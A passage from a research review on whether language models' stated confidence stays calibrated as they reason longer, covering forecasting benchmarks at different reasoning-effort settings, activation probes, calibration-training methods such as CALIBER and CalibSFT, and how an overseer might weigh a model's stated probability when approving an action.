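Without seeds, the belief that the model settled into was much less accurate than its ordinary answer, so it is hard to accept that belief as the model's real one. The prompt for the list is long and asks for random samples, which may make the model answer worse. Seeds restore the accuracy, perhaps because the model continues their pattern of sensible answers.

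Calibration didn't reliably improve when drift fell. Adding five seeds made ECE worse on the common-sense questions and better on the general-knowledge ones, though combining training with five seeds still improved on the ordinary answer for both. For a second model, OLMo-3-7B, the same combination made the Brier score slightly worse on two of three question sets. On the third, the Brier score for ordinary answers is too high to be consistent with their accuracy and ECE.

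Kim and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't guarantee calibration. Calibration also seems possible without coherence, since *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025) reports that models that violate the martingale property can still give calibrated uncertainty estimates.

### Why a list of answers is not longer reasoning

As a chain of thought grows, the model may find a proof, notice a mistake or invent a memory, and any of these can give it a reason to change its answer. A list of letters contains no argument, only the model's own previous guesses. The model is also instructed to sample each answer independently and ignore the earlier ones. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would never change its probabilities, so the drift partly measures how well the model follows it.

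The number of answers is also different from the number of reasoning tokens. Beliefs settle after five letters, but we can't infer from this how long a chain of thought has to be before stated confidence settles, or whether it settles at all.

In an exploratory experiment that comes closer to reasoning, Kim and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model write a series of worked solutions to school mathematics problems and GPQA questions. They turned each solution into a list of numbers representing its content, averaged these over many runs, and compared the averages at positions five solutions apart. The averages differed most at the start and became more alike later in the series, and seed solutions sped up this convergence. But two solutions can use nearly the same words and reach different answers, so similar text doesn't show that the model's confidence has settled. The experiment also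 compares only complete solutions, so it doesn't track how a belief changes during the reasoning within a solution.

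## Probability forecasts at low and high reasoning effort

In forecasting, the stated probability is itself the answer, whereas in most of the experiments so far a model gives an answer and then its confidence in that answer. If a model puts the chance of a strike by December at 30%, the event is fixed, so the figure can't rise just because the model switched to a better answer. If the event happens after training, the model also can't have learned the outcome in training. Metaculus, a forecasting site that runs tournaments for people and AI systems, gives this as a main advantage of such tests.

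In most experiments that vary reasoning effort, forecasts improve with effort only up to a point. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from reasoning, because many forecasting systems also search for more evidence at higher effort.

### What the scores measure

The Brier score rewards calibration and discrimination together. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, tested four models on 1,417 yes-or-no questions and split each model's score into parts:

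Brier score = score of the base rate + calibration error − refinement

Always forecasting the base rate, which is the share of events that happened, would have scored about 0.20. Refinement is the gain from giving higher probabilities to the events that happen. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.131, with a calibration error of 0.005 and refinement of 0.073. Grok 4.20 had the smallest calibration error, 0.003, but the worst score, 0.165, because its refinement was only 0.039.

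A Brier skill score compares a forecaster with a reference. The usual version is 1 minus the forecaster's Brier score divided by the reference's, so zero means no better than the reference. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, use the same name for a different formula, because their questions have no list of options and the model has to name the possible outcomes itself:

skill = 1 − Σ (p(o) − 1[o = y])²

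The sum covers every outcome o that the model names, plus the true outcome y. A model scores 1 if it gives the right outcome 100%, 0 if it names nothing, and −1 if it gives a wrong outcome 100%. For example, Goel and colleagues show GPT-5.5's forecast of Nepal's next prime minister, which gave Balendra Shah 34% and four other people 18%, 12%, 8% and 5%. Shah took office, so the forecast scored 0.51. If someone not on the list had taken office, it would have scored −0.17.

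Overconfidence lowers the score sharply under this formula. If a model gives one outcome per question, assigns it probability p and is right with frequency q, its average score is p(2q − p), which is negative whenever p is more than twice q. A model that is right 25% of the time averages +0.06 at a stated confidence of 25% and −0.19 at a stated confidence of 75%.

### Five effort settings in FutureSim

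FutureSim replays the news from 24 December 2025 to 28 March 2026, one day at a time. The model can search an archive of about seven million articles up to the simulated date and revise its forecasts on 330 questions until each one resolves. The researchers built their own archive because a commercial search engine revealed events after the simulated date. For example, on a simulated 30 January, the search engine returned a page that named the medallists of a ski race held in February.

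GPT-5.5 was tested at all five of its effort settings, from "none" to "xhigh". With no reasoning, its skill score was strongly negative, although its accuracy (how often the outcome it rated most likely was right) suffered much less. Allowing any reasoning produced the largest improvement in skill. Both measures improved with effort up to "high" and then levelled off, with accuracy at 24.8% at "xhigh".

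Without reasoning, the model's skill score was very negative but its accuracy was only moderately lower, which suggests that its probabilities were much too high. So reasoning probably reduced its overconfidence, unlike in the experiments on factual questions where confidence rose faster than accuracy. This fits the earlier suggestion that early reasoning removes much of a model's overconfidence and later reasoning adds little.

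GPT-5.5 was probably still overconfident at maximum effort. It gave a probability of at least 75% to about 9% of its wrong answers, or roughly 23 questions. For three-quarters of its answers at that confidence to be right, it would also have had to give at least 75% to nearly 70 of its roughly 82 right answers.

### Reasoning or evidence

GPT-5.5 made many more tool calls at high effort than at lower settings. The experiment therefore shows the overall effect of raising the setting, but not whether any improvement came from better reasoning about the same evidence or from finding more evidence.

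Other tests in FutureSim kept the effort at xhigh and varied the evidence. When the researchers stopped adding new articles after the first day, final accuracy was 17.9% instead of 24.8%. The model kept revising its forecasts without new evidence, grew more confident, and ended with a negative skill score. This is the closest FutureSim comes to testing longer reasoning on fixed evidence, and calibration got worse. But the model revisited its forecasts over 88 simulated days, which is very different from one longer chain of thought. Across models, Goel and colleagues also saw agents sometimes treat their own earlier notes as established facts.

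Metaculus keeps the evidence closer to constant by running simple bots that all use the same prompt and receive a news summary instead of searching for themselves. For some models, it runs one bot labelled "high" and another with no label, which presumably uses the default effort. The table gives scores from Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, where higher is better.

| Model | No effort label | High effort |
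|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.71 | 13.59 |
| o3 | 13.61 | 14.47 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13.74 | 16.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.03 | 14.91 |

These differences are small. On yes-or-no questions, 2 points is about what a forecaster would gain by always giving the eventual outcome 51% instead of 50%. Metaculus also found a gain for GPT-5.2 in a tournament in early 2026, from 6.47 to 8.62, but each score had a margin of error of about 3 points. Four of the five models did better at high effort, so a small benefit is likely, though the evidence for any one model is weak.

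Comparisons between different models can't settle whether longer reasoning harms calibration. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that it does, because GPT-5.2 at xhigh effort had an ECE of 0.395 on prediction-market questions, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.120 and wrote about one twenty-sixth as many tokens. But without a run of GPT-5.2 at lower effort, the overconfidence could just as well come from the model itself. A more recent leaderboard from FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, has the same limitation because it lists GPT-6 Astra only at low effort and Claude Opus 5 only at xhigh.

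### A procedure that makes effort matter less

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, varied the effort of two kinds of agent, both built on GPT-5.4. The ordinary agent alternates between reasoning and web searches and then writes down a probability. The structured agent, AuditForecast, first chooses a quantitative model and uses code to calculate a base probability, p₀. It then looks for facts that the quantitative model leaves out. For each fact it estimates a likelihood ratio (LR), which is how many times more probable that fact would be if the event were going to happen than if it were not. Code combines the results:

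p / (1 − p) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

Suppose the base probability that a share price will pass some threshold is 20%, or odds of 0.25. If the agent assigns a ratio of 2 to a strong earnings report and 0.8 to a falling market, the odds become 0.25 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the forecast is about 29%.

On 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, AuditForecast had better Brier scores than the ordinary agent at low, medium and high effort. The ordinary agent did much worse at low effort than at the other settings, while AuditForecast's score changed relatively little.

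The formula may explain much of this stability. In about 92% of its stock price forecasts, AuditForecast used a standard distribution for the future price to calculate the chance of passing the threshold. That calculation gives the same result at any effort if the inputs are the same. It would help much less with a question like who will lead Nepal. The procedure also directs the agent's searches, so this experiment doesn't separate the effects of reasoning and evidence either.

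Ninety questions is also a small sample. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports a margin of error of about 0.003 for the difference between two forecasters on 1,810 shared questions. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so it would be around 0.013 for 90 similar ones. On the full set of Polymarket questions, at medium effort, AuditForecast led the ordinary agent by 0.012, which would be hard to detect with 90 questions. The large gap at low effort is therefore better supported than the smaller gaps at medium and high effort.

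### Numerical estimates without search

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked nine reasoning models 400 questions, such as what percentage of people from Germany are extremely conscientious. The models gave an estimate and a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. In the main test they couldn't search, so only their reasoning could change with effort. The questions were about the past rather than the future, but the researchers calculated the answers from raw data so that models couldn't just recall a published figure.

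The table shows rounded figures for four of the models. The error is the median distance from the true value, as a percentage of that value. Gemini 3 Pro has no result for medium effort.

| Model | No usable answer: low | Medium | High | Error: low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 12% | 13% | 71% | 39% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | – | 0% | 16% | – | 21% |
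| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 89% | 15% | 0% | 6% | 26% | 24% |

GPT-5.2's forecasts improved a lot from low to medium effort and almost not at all after that. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner answered only about 45 of the 400 questions, because it usually used up its 2,000 tokens before reaching an answer. Those it finished were probably easy, which may be why it seems to get four times worse with more reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro also answered fewer questions at low effort. Claude Opus 4.5's results are the easiest to interpret because it answered nearly everything at every setting, and effort made no real difference to its accuracy.

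All the models were badly overconfident. Their 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the effort. With more effort the ranges got wider relative to the estimates, but they didn't contain the true value significantly more often. The ranges might have widened because reasoning made the models less sure, or because some models answered harder questions only at higher effort. Comparing only the questions that a model answered at every setting would help tell these explanations apart.

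### Steady averages and moving forecasts

An average score can level off while the individual forecasts keep changing. Suppose a model gives 80% to an event that happens and 40% to one that doesn't. Its Brier score is (0.04 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.10. At a higher reasoning effort, it gives the same events 60% and 20%. Both forecasts have fallen by 20 points, but the score is still 0.10.

Individual forecasts also vary between runs at the same effort, though the overall score can stay the same. Liptay and colleagues ran their Opus 4.6 agent twice on 1,367 questions and got a Brier score of 0.130 both times. They also ran it eight times on 200 hard questions, and on 38% of these, some runs put the event above 50% and others below. They chose the 200 partly because another model's forecasts had varied on them, so typical questions would show less disagreement.

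A low median spread can also hide very unstable forecasts. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), models forecast whether cancer drug trials would be completed. Over six runs, the median standard deviation of a trial's forecast was about 2 percentage points for every model. But 43% of DeepSeek's forecasts were the same in every run, while 21% jumped between 0 and 100.

For an ideal reasoner, the expected improvement in the Brier score equals the mean squared change in the forecast. In the earlier example of an hour's thought, both are 0.125. So if an ideal reasoner's score levels off, its forecasts must have stopped changing too. If GPT-5.5's forecasts differ between high and xhigh by more than chance would explain, but its score stays the same, the extra reasoning is changing the forecasts without improving them.

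FutureSim, AuditForecast, Hobor and colleagues, and Metaculus all report results by reasoning effort as averages over many questions. None lists the probability a model gave to the same question at each effort setting, so readers can't check from the published results whether a model's forecast for a given question changes with effort.

Such a list would need repeated runs at every effort setting, to separate the effect of effort from chance variation. On the 200 difficult questions, the Opus 4.6 agent's forecasts had an average standard deviation of 8 points, so two runs at the same effort would typically differ by about 11 points, a mean squared difference of about 0.013. Suppose the mean squared difference between low-effort and high-effort runs were 0.030. If chance variation is the same at both settings, effort accounts for the remaining 0.017. An ideal reasoner's Brier score would improve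 by that same 0.017. If the agent's score didn't improve at all, the changes were useless on balance. The same data could be used to test for belief entrenchment, by checking whether the low-effort forecast predicts the direction of the change.

The evidence would also have to stay fixed. Liptay and colleagues have already had models forecast from research summaries gathered in advance, with no further searching. Opus 4.6 scored 0.153 in that test, compared with 0.131 when it did its own research. Repeating the test a few times at each of several effort settings would separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of search.

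## Whether the stated number follows the reasoning, and training it to do so

A model's stated confidence can change during longer reasoning even when nothing in the reasoning caused the change. It may depend mostly on the question, the answer, or the model's tendency to stand by that answer. In that case, a steady number may show only that the chain of thought doesn't affect it.

### Readiness to submit

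*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared a model's stated confidence with a choice it made later. The model first answered a question. In a separate call, it received the question and its answer again and rated how likely the answer was to be correct by picking one of ten classes. In a third call, it chose either to show the answer to a user or to abstain, in which case the user would see "I don't know". The model had no information about this choice when it gave its confidence. For reasoning models, the second and third calls also included the model's own chain of thought.

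Kumaran calculated how well stated confidence predicted whether the answer was right and whether the model would submit it. Across four reasoning models and four question sets, confidence predicted submission better than correctness in 15 of 16 comparisons, with a median difference of 0.16 in AUROC. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects the model's readiness to submit its answer. It still carries some information about correctness.

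The difference between the AUROC for predicting submission and the AUROC for predicting correctness isn't enough to show this, because a perfectly calibrated model can also have such a difference. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and 60% to another 100, of which 60 are right. It submits the first group and abstains on the second. Its confidence predicts submission with an AUROC of 1, but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70. The difference is 0.30, almost twice the median that Kumaran found.

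Kumaran recognises this problem and runs a further test, which removes the part of stated confidence that the answer's token probability can predict and checks what the remainder predicts. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should predict nothing. In models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

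This is good evidence for those models, because their token probabilities were a better guide to correctness than their stated confidence. It is harder to apply to reasoning models, whose token probabilities are not very informative once the chain has reached an answer. Stated confidence was the better guide in four of the seven comparisons where Kumaran had both measures. When token probabilities measure the evidence poorly, removing them leaves much of the evidence in the remainder. The result for reasoning models therefore rests more on the simple AUROC difference, which has an innocent explanation.

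Kumaran also probed the activations of Gemma 4 31B with its reasoning switched off. The probe used activations from just after the answer, before the model received the prompt about abstaining. Its AUROC was 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later abstain, but only 0.66 for predicting whether the answer was correct. Shifting the activations along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the model abstained, so stated confidence and the decision to abstain share some internal mechanisms, at least in this model.

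None of these tests varied the length of the reasoning. If the finding holds at every length, higher stated confidence at high effort may partly mean that the model has become more likely to submit an answer. Some of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested did answer questions at high effort that they had declined at low effort. Asking a model at each effort level for both its confidence and its choice to answer or decline would show whether confidence and the share of questions answered rise together while accuracy stays flat.

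### Confidence before and after a hesitation

A more direct way to test whether confidence follows a chain is to measure it before and after an expression of doubt. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* does this for two models that answer questions about images, Qwen3-VL-4B and VL-Calibration-4B, a version of the first with extra training to state calibrated confidence. The researchers searched the models' chains for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck". They cut the chain just before each phrase and again at the end of the sentence that followed, and attached the model's original final answer both times. They then calculated the average confidence score, from 0 to 10, implied by the model's token probabilities.

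Confidence changed by at most two percentage points in 78.5% of cases for Qwen3-VL and 49.0% for the calibration-trained model. Neither model's confidence systematically fell.

The stated confidence changed little after a hesitation, but it isn't clear that it should have changed more. A model may write "wait" out of habit. In the mathematics chains that Mallappa studied, such words were only slightly more common in chains that ended in a wrong answer. One sentence also leaves the model little room to find a mistake. To show that the small change was an error, the researchers would need evidence that answers following a hesitation were right less often than the confidence at that point implied.

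In another test, the researchers hid the whole chain of reasoning from the model when it gave its confidence, but left the answer visible. Across ten question sets, seeing the chain raised Qwen3-VL-4B's average confidence by 4.3 points and lowered the trained model's by 1.2. They interpreted an average change near zero as a sign that the model ignores the chain. But an ideal reasoner's average change would also be zero, because its rises and falls in confidence should cancel out (the martingale property). The average size of the changes, regardless of direction, would have been more informative.

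Tests with planted errors give stronger evidence. The researchers took correct solutions written by another model and changed one thing in the image description, the reasoning or the final answer. Models with four and eight billion parameters reported confidence only 5 to 8 points lower on average for the faulty versions. Some errors were subtle, and a separate model picked out the faulty version only about three-quarters of the time. But a changed final answer contradicts the reasoning right above it, so it should have lowered confidence a lot.

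Calibration training cut the smaller model's ECE from 0.432 to 0.116 and raised its AUROC from 0.537 to 0.764, but it hardly changed the drop in confidence after a planted error, which went from 5.9 points to 5.3. The improvement must have come from something other than greater sensitivity to errors in the text, perhaps from recognising which questions are hard. The researchers say that calibration training can make the disconnect between confidence and reasoning worse, but their evidence is mixed. The trained model's confidence changed more often at hesitations than the original model's, and some other training methods made confidence more sensitive to the reasoning.

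These are small models working with images. Yoon and colleagues found that removing backtracking from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning chain made its calibration much worse, so stated confidence depends on the chain in at least one model.

### What a probe can read

A model's activations may contain a better confidence estimate than the number it states. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the activations of two reasoning models at the last token before the answer. They used the models' answers to 10,000 trivia questions, labelled right or wrong, as training data. The table compares the probe with the confidence stated by one of the models, Qwen3-14B.

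| Questions | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the probe was trained on right and wrong labels and the stated number was not. Xi and colleagues also recalibrated the stated number using labelled trivia questions, which lowered its ECE on new trivia questions to 0.013, as good as the probe's. But on the other three sets, the recalibrated number had an average ECE of 0.274, compared with about 0.056 for the probe. The probe therefore stays better calibrated on factual questions unlike those in its training.

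The probe worked less well on the mathematics problems in MATH-500, where it still ranked answers usefully but its probabilities were wrong. It also failed to detect firm misconceptions. Xi and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe gave that answer an average probability of 67%.

The probe also seems to capture little about the particular chain the model has just written. When Xi and colleagues tested it on separating right from wrong runs on the same question, its AUROC was only 0.65. It mainly distinguishes questions the model can answer from questions it can't. Iwase and colleagues similarly found that stated confidence was close to useless for choosing between runs on the same problem.

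### Confidence stated before the work

If much of a model's stated confidence comes from the question, the model should be able to give a fairly good estimate before it starts work. To test this, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state its chance for each. The model then worked on them for almost three weeks, with search tools, computation and several copies running in parallel. The researchers checked the proofs with Lean, a proof-verification program.

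They excluded 13 problems that had already been solved, had flawed statements, or had no clear true-or-false answer. On the remaining 87, the model's average stated probability was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but it settled nine.

| Stated probability | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

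The model settled nine of the 87 open problems, but the probabilities were far too high. Their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. They still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 problems with a probability of at least 75% (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%).

The ranking is uncertain because there were only nine successes. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.91 for the AUROC. The true uncertainty is greater because some of the problems were linked, with one argument settling three of them and another settling two.

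The request may have inflated the model's probabilities. The model had to produce 100 problems with a probability of at least 50%, and almost half of those that counted got between 50% and 59%. If it couldn't find enough suitable problems, it could fill the list only by overstating its chances. The event it was forecasting was also vague, because the request mentioned "one or two focused sessions" but the work had no fixed budget. More time might settle some of the 75 problems still open.

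The model gave these probabilities before it began reasoning, as estimates of how likely its final answers were to be correct. Khaitan and colleagues describe cases where the model mistook a plausible reduction to another problem for a full proof. They didn't report a second probability from partway through the work, which would have shown whether the model's confidence fell as its approaches failed.

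### Separate targets before and after thinking

*CALIBER* trains a model to state one probability before it reasons and another after it answers. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question many times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a higher reward than its other attempts.

The researchers argue that each figure needs a target suited to what the model knows when it states it. Let cᵢ be 1 if attempt i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let N be the number of attempts. The targets are

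target before thinking = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

target after answering = cᵢ

The full reward for attempt i is

Rᵢ = cᵢ + formatᵢ + [1 − (before − share right)²] + [1 − (after − cᵢ)²]

where formatᵢ is 1 if the response has the required layout. Suppose 24 of 32 attempts at a question are right. The target before thinking is 0.75 in all 32. After answering, it is 1 in the 24 right attempts and 0 in the other eight. These extreme targets don't force extreme confidence. If the model can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones, the figure that earns the most on average is still 0.75. It gains by moving away from 0.75 only if the chain or the answer gives it a reason.

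The researchers trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems with numerical answers. On new problems of the same kind, the smaller model's late figure had an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.208 before the training and 0.059 for the best method that trains a single figure. For the larger model, ECE was 0.022 with CALIBER and 0.023 with another method, but the other method's figure was almost constant and its AUROC was near chance, compared with 0.797 for CALIBER. Accuracy was one or two points lower than with ordinary training for right answers.

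The early and late figures can also test the martingale property, which requires their averages to match. The table gives both averages and the accuracy, in per cent, calculated from the published averages for right and wrong answers.

| Questions | 7B: before | After | Accuracy | 30B: before | After | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 75 | 77 | 78 | 93 | 83 | 82 |
| GPQA | 52 | 43 | 38 | 89 | 59 | 58 |
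| TriviaQA | 59 | 71 | 63 | 89 | 68 | 57 |
| SimpleQA | 37 | 35 | 5 | 88 | 45 | 5 |

The larger model's confidence fell by between 10 and 43 points, a predictable direction. Its early confidence was too high, staying around 90% on every set, including one where the model got only 5% of answers right. The smaller model was better calibrated on mathematics, where its average confidence nearly matched its average accuracy. On TriviaQA, its confidence rose from slightly too low to clearly too high.

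The larger model's early figure may be poor because it had less training. The researchers first trained the early figure alone, for 400 steps in the smaller model but only 100 in the larger one. They did this because all attempts at a question share the same early target, so if the model also states nearly the same figure each time, the reward barely distinguishes the attempts.

The late figure did reflect new information. On mathematics, the larger model's early confidence averaged 94% for questions it went on to get right and 91% for those it got wrong. After reasoning, the averages were 87% and 65%. In one example from the smaller model, a person with flu starts an outbreak that reaches 196 people after two rounds, and the question is how many people each person infects per round. The model set up the wrong equation, got about 13.5 where it needed a whole number, and guessed 14. The correct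 answer is 13, because each round multiplies the total by 14. The model's confidence fell from 80% to 30%. The stated number clearly followed the reasoning here, though the researchers chose the example to illustrate this.

To test whether it matters which target each figure is trained to predict, they also swapped the targets, so that the early figure had to predict the single attempt and the late figure the average. The larger model's ECE rose from 0.022 to 0.087 on mathematics and from 0.025 to 0.143 on GPQA. For the smaller model, swapping slightly improved ECE on mathematics but worsened it on the other three sets. The swapped run's first stage is reported as 400 steps, whereas CALIBER used 100 for the larger model, so part of that model's difference may come from the schedule.

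Even with the matched targets, calibration is poor on very hard factual questions. On SimpleQA, the two models ended with average confidence of 35% and 45% but got only about 5% right.

### Teaching the model to state the probe's number

Because most users can't run a probe, Xi and colleagues trained the model to state their probe's figure itself. They sampled 20 responses to each trivia question, scored each one with the probe, and replaced the confidence figures in the text with that score. In one response, the model said with 85% confidence that York was the first British city to be a European City of Culture. The correct answer is Glasgow. The researchers changed 85 to 66 and left the rest of the text alone. Another model discarded responses whose tone no longer matched the number, and the researchers trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on the rest.

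The table shows the effect of different labels. The last two columns are averages over the three question sets not used in training.

| Label in the training text | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Model's original figure | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Share of attempts that were right | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Probe's score for the response | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
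| Probe's average for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

Training on the same texts with their original confidence figures changed little, so the new labels produced nearly all of the gain. Training on the probe's labels also worked better than training on the share of attempts the model got right, even though that share more accurately estimated how often the model could answer each question. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because they come from information already in the activations.

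The best label was the probe's average for the question, which is the same for every response to that question. A model that learned this label perfectly would state the same confidence after a good chain of reasoning as after a bad one. Training can therefore greatly improve calibration without making the stated number follow the reasoning. That may be enough to decide which questions to send to an expert, but it won't show whether a particular chain went wrong.

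A rival method, ConfTuner, trains only the final number. It had a higher AUROC on the other sets (0.815) and a slightly better Brier score. But some responses also state a confidence figure in the chain of reasoning, and in 28% of those, ConfTuner's final figure differed from the earlier one by more than 20 points. With the probe's labels, the gap was that large in 0.1% of such responses, because the researchers had rewritten both numbers to match.

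### A habit of high numbers

Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs that a model produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) that this is a serious problem for training stated confidence, because models start out giving one of a few high figures almost every time. In three models, fewer than 5% of responses to mathematics problems had a stated confidence below 50%.

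They describe the effect with a formula. Let πᵢ be the probability that the model states the figure cᵢ, uᵢ the average reward for stating it, and J the average reward over all figures. The pressure that training puts on the model to state cᵢ more often is

πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

Suppose a model gets 40% of some type of question right and loses reward equal to the squared error of its stated confidence. It states 95% on 99 occasions out of 100 and 40% on the other one. The average reward is −0.54 for stating 95% and −0.24 for stating 40%. Stating 40% earns much more reward, but the training pressure towards it is only about 0.003. If the model stated the two figures equally often, the pressure would be about 0.076, or 25 times as great.

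Their experiments fit this account. They trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that gave credit for right answers and subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence. ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise, and the model kept stating only a few different confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

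The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples before reinforcement learning starts. The target confidence for each response is halfway between the share of attempts at the question that were right and that response's own result, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of 50 attempts are right, the target is 0.8 for the right ones and 0.3 for the wrong ones. The examples include equal numbers at every target value, so the model learns to state low figures as well as high ones. It learns confidence from all the responses but learns how to reason only from the right ones.

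Starting from this stage improved average ECE and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried. With the squared-error reward, ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other kinds of questions. The halfway target is the kind of compromise that *CALIBER* argues against, because it pulls the confidence in an obviously wrong attempt up towards the average for the question. Here it is only a starting point, which the later rewards can correct.

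### Overconfidence in the answer's token

A similar problem affects the probability of the answer's token. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, an Amazon study by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions and to decide whether a prompt is safe. It measured a model's confidence as the probability of the token that gives the decision, such as "B" or "Unsafe".

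Rewarding right answers made the models more accurate but left them very overconfident. To find the cause, the researchers sampled 64 responses to each question before the training. Between 94.6% and 99.9% of the responses, depending on the model and task, gave the decision token a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right. They argue that the chain of thought already contains a decision, so the decision token only copies it, along with its overconfidence. Even a reward for good calibration would then have almost no well-calibrated responses to reinforce.

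Yaldiz and colleagues also trained the models to give the decision without reasoning first, which greatly improved calibration. For the smallest model, on commonsense questions, ECE was 0.074 with this training and 0.244 after reinforcement learning with reasoning. Accuracy was five points lower without the reasoning. They then changed the reinforcement learning to adjust the decision token's probability directly, which lowered ECE by up to 9 percentage points and kept accuracy about the same.

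This doesn't apply directly to stated confidence, because a token's probability is also the chance that the model will write it. If a chain concludes that the answer is B and training lowers the probability of "B" to 70%, a model that samples its tokens according to their probabilities will give another answer 30% of the time. Always choosing the most likely token can avoid this. A stated figure doesn't have the problem, because the model can write "B" with near certainty and then write "70%".

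### Reasoning for longer than in training

Anyone who plans to raise a model's thinking budget needs to know whether trained confidence stays calibrated when the model reasons for longer than it did in training. There is little evidence on this. CALIBER's training limited each response to 16,384 tokens, and the paper reports no test at different budgets. Xi and colleagues' main tests vary the questions, not the budget.

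Wang and colleagues compared models with and without CalibSFT on AIME 2026 problems at a range of token limits. CalibSFT gave a lower ECE at every limit, and at 10,000 tokens it reduced ECE from 0.227 to 0.110. Accuracy was similar. They present this as a check that the benefit holds across token limits, not as a test beyond the length used in training, so it is still unclear whether the benefit extends to longer reasoning.

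A model trained with these methods may be miscalibrated when it reasons for longer, because they all teach it how reliable its reasoning was during training. With a budget four times as large, it may solve problems it couldn't solve before, which would make its confidence too low, or it may spend the extra tokens going over a wrong answer, which could make its confidence too high. A model that learned one figure per question would not have learned to adjust it in either case.

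A suitable test would be to train a model with a cap of 16,000 tokens, then run it on the same questions at 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000, using problems hard enough to need the extra tokens. Average confidence should rise and fall with accuracy across budgets, and AUROC shouldn't drop. If the model also states a probability before thinking, the researchers should tell it the budget, because its chance of success depends on how many tokens it can use.

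## How overseers should use a confidence that more thinking would change

An overseer is the person or system that must decide whether to rely on a model's answer. Given a stated confidence such as 92%, the overseer can act on it, correct it, or have the model think for longer first. The best choice depends on how more thinking would change the confidence, and why.

### One approval decision

Suppose a model proposes to run a script on a company's servers and states a 92% probability that the script is safe. Approving a safe script gains 1, approving an unsafe one loses 9, and rejecting it gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability that the script is safe, approval is worth

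p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9

on average. This is positive only if p is above 90%. At 92%, approving now is worth 0.20.

The overseer could also let the model think for another 10,000 tokens. Suppose this would move the figure to 99% with probability 32/39 or to 60% with probability 7/39, and that these later figures are calibrated. Their average is 92%, so the expected movement doesn't mean the present figure is wrong. At 99%, the overseer approves the script and expects to gain 0.90. At 60%, approval would be worth −3, so the overseer rejects it and gets zero. Thinking first is therefore worth 32/39 × 0.90, or about 0.74, before subtracting the value of the resources it uses. This is about 0.54 more than approving now, so the extra thinking is worthwhile if those resources are worth less than 0.54.

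If an overseer approved 3,900 scripts like this one, 312 unsafe ones would get through. Thinking first would stop 280 of those, but would also lead the overseer to reject 420 safe ones.

The overseer should respond differently if past records show that confidence rises with the budget while accuracy doesn't. Suppose the model's figure for such scripts averages 85% with a small budget, 92% with a medium one and 97% with a large one, and rises about equally for safe and unsafe scripts. If 85% of the scripts turn out to be safe, the overseer should read a figure of 92% at the medium budget as roughly 85%. Approval is then worth −0.50, so the overseer should reject the script. More thinking would only raise the figure to about 97%, which is even further from 85%. Briggs's formula makes the same correction when a later credence is expected to be too high.

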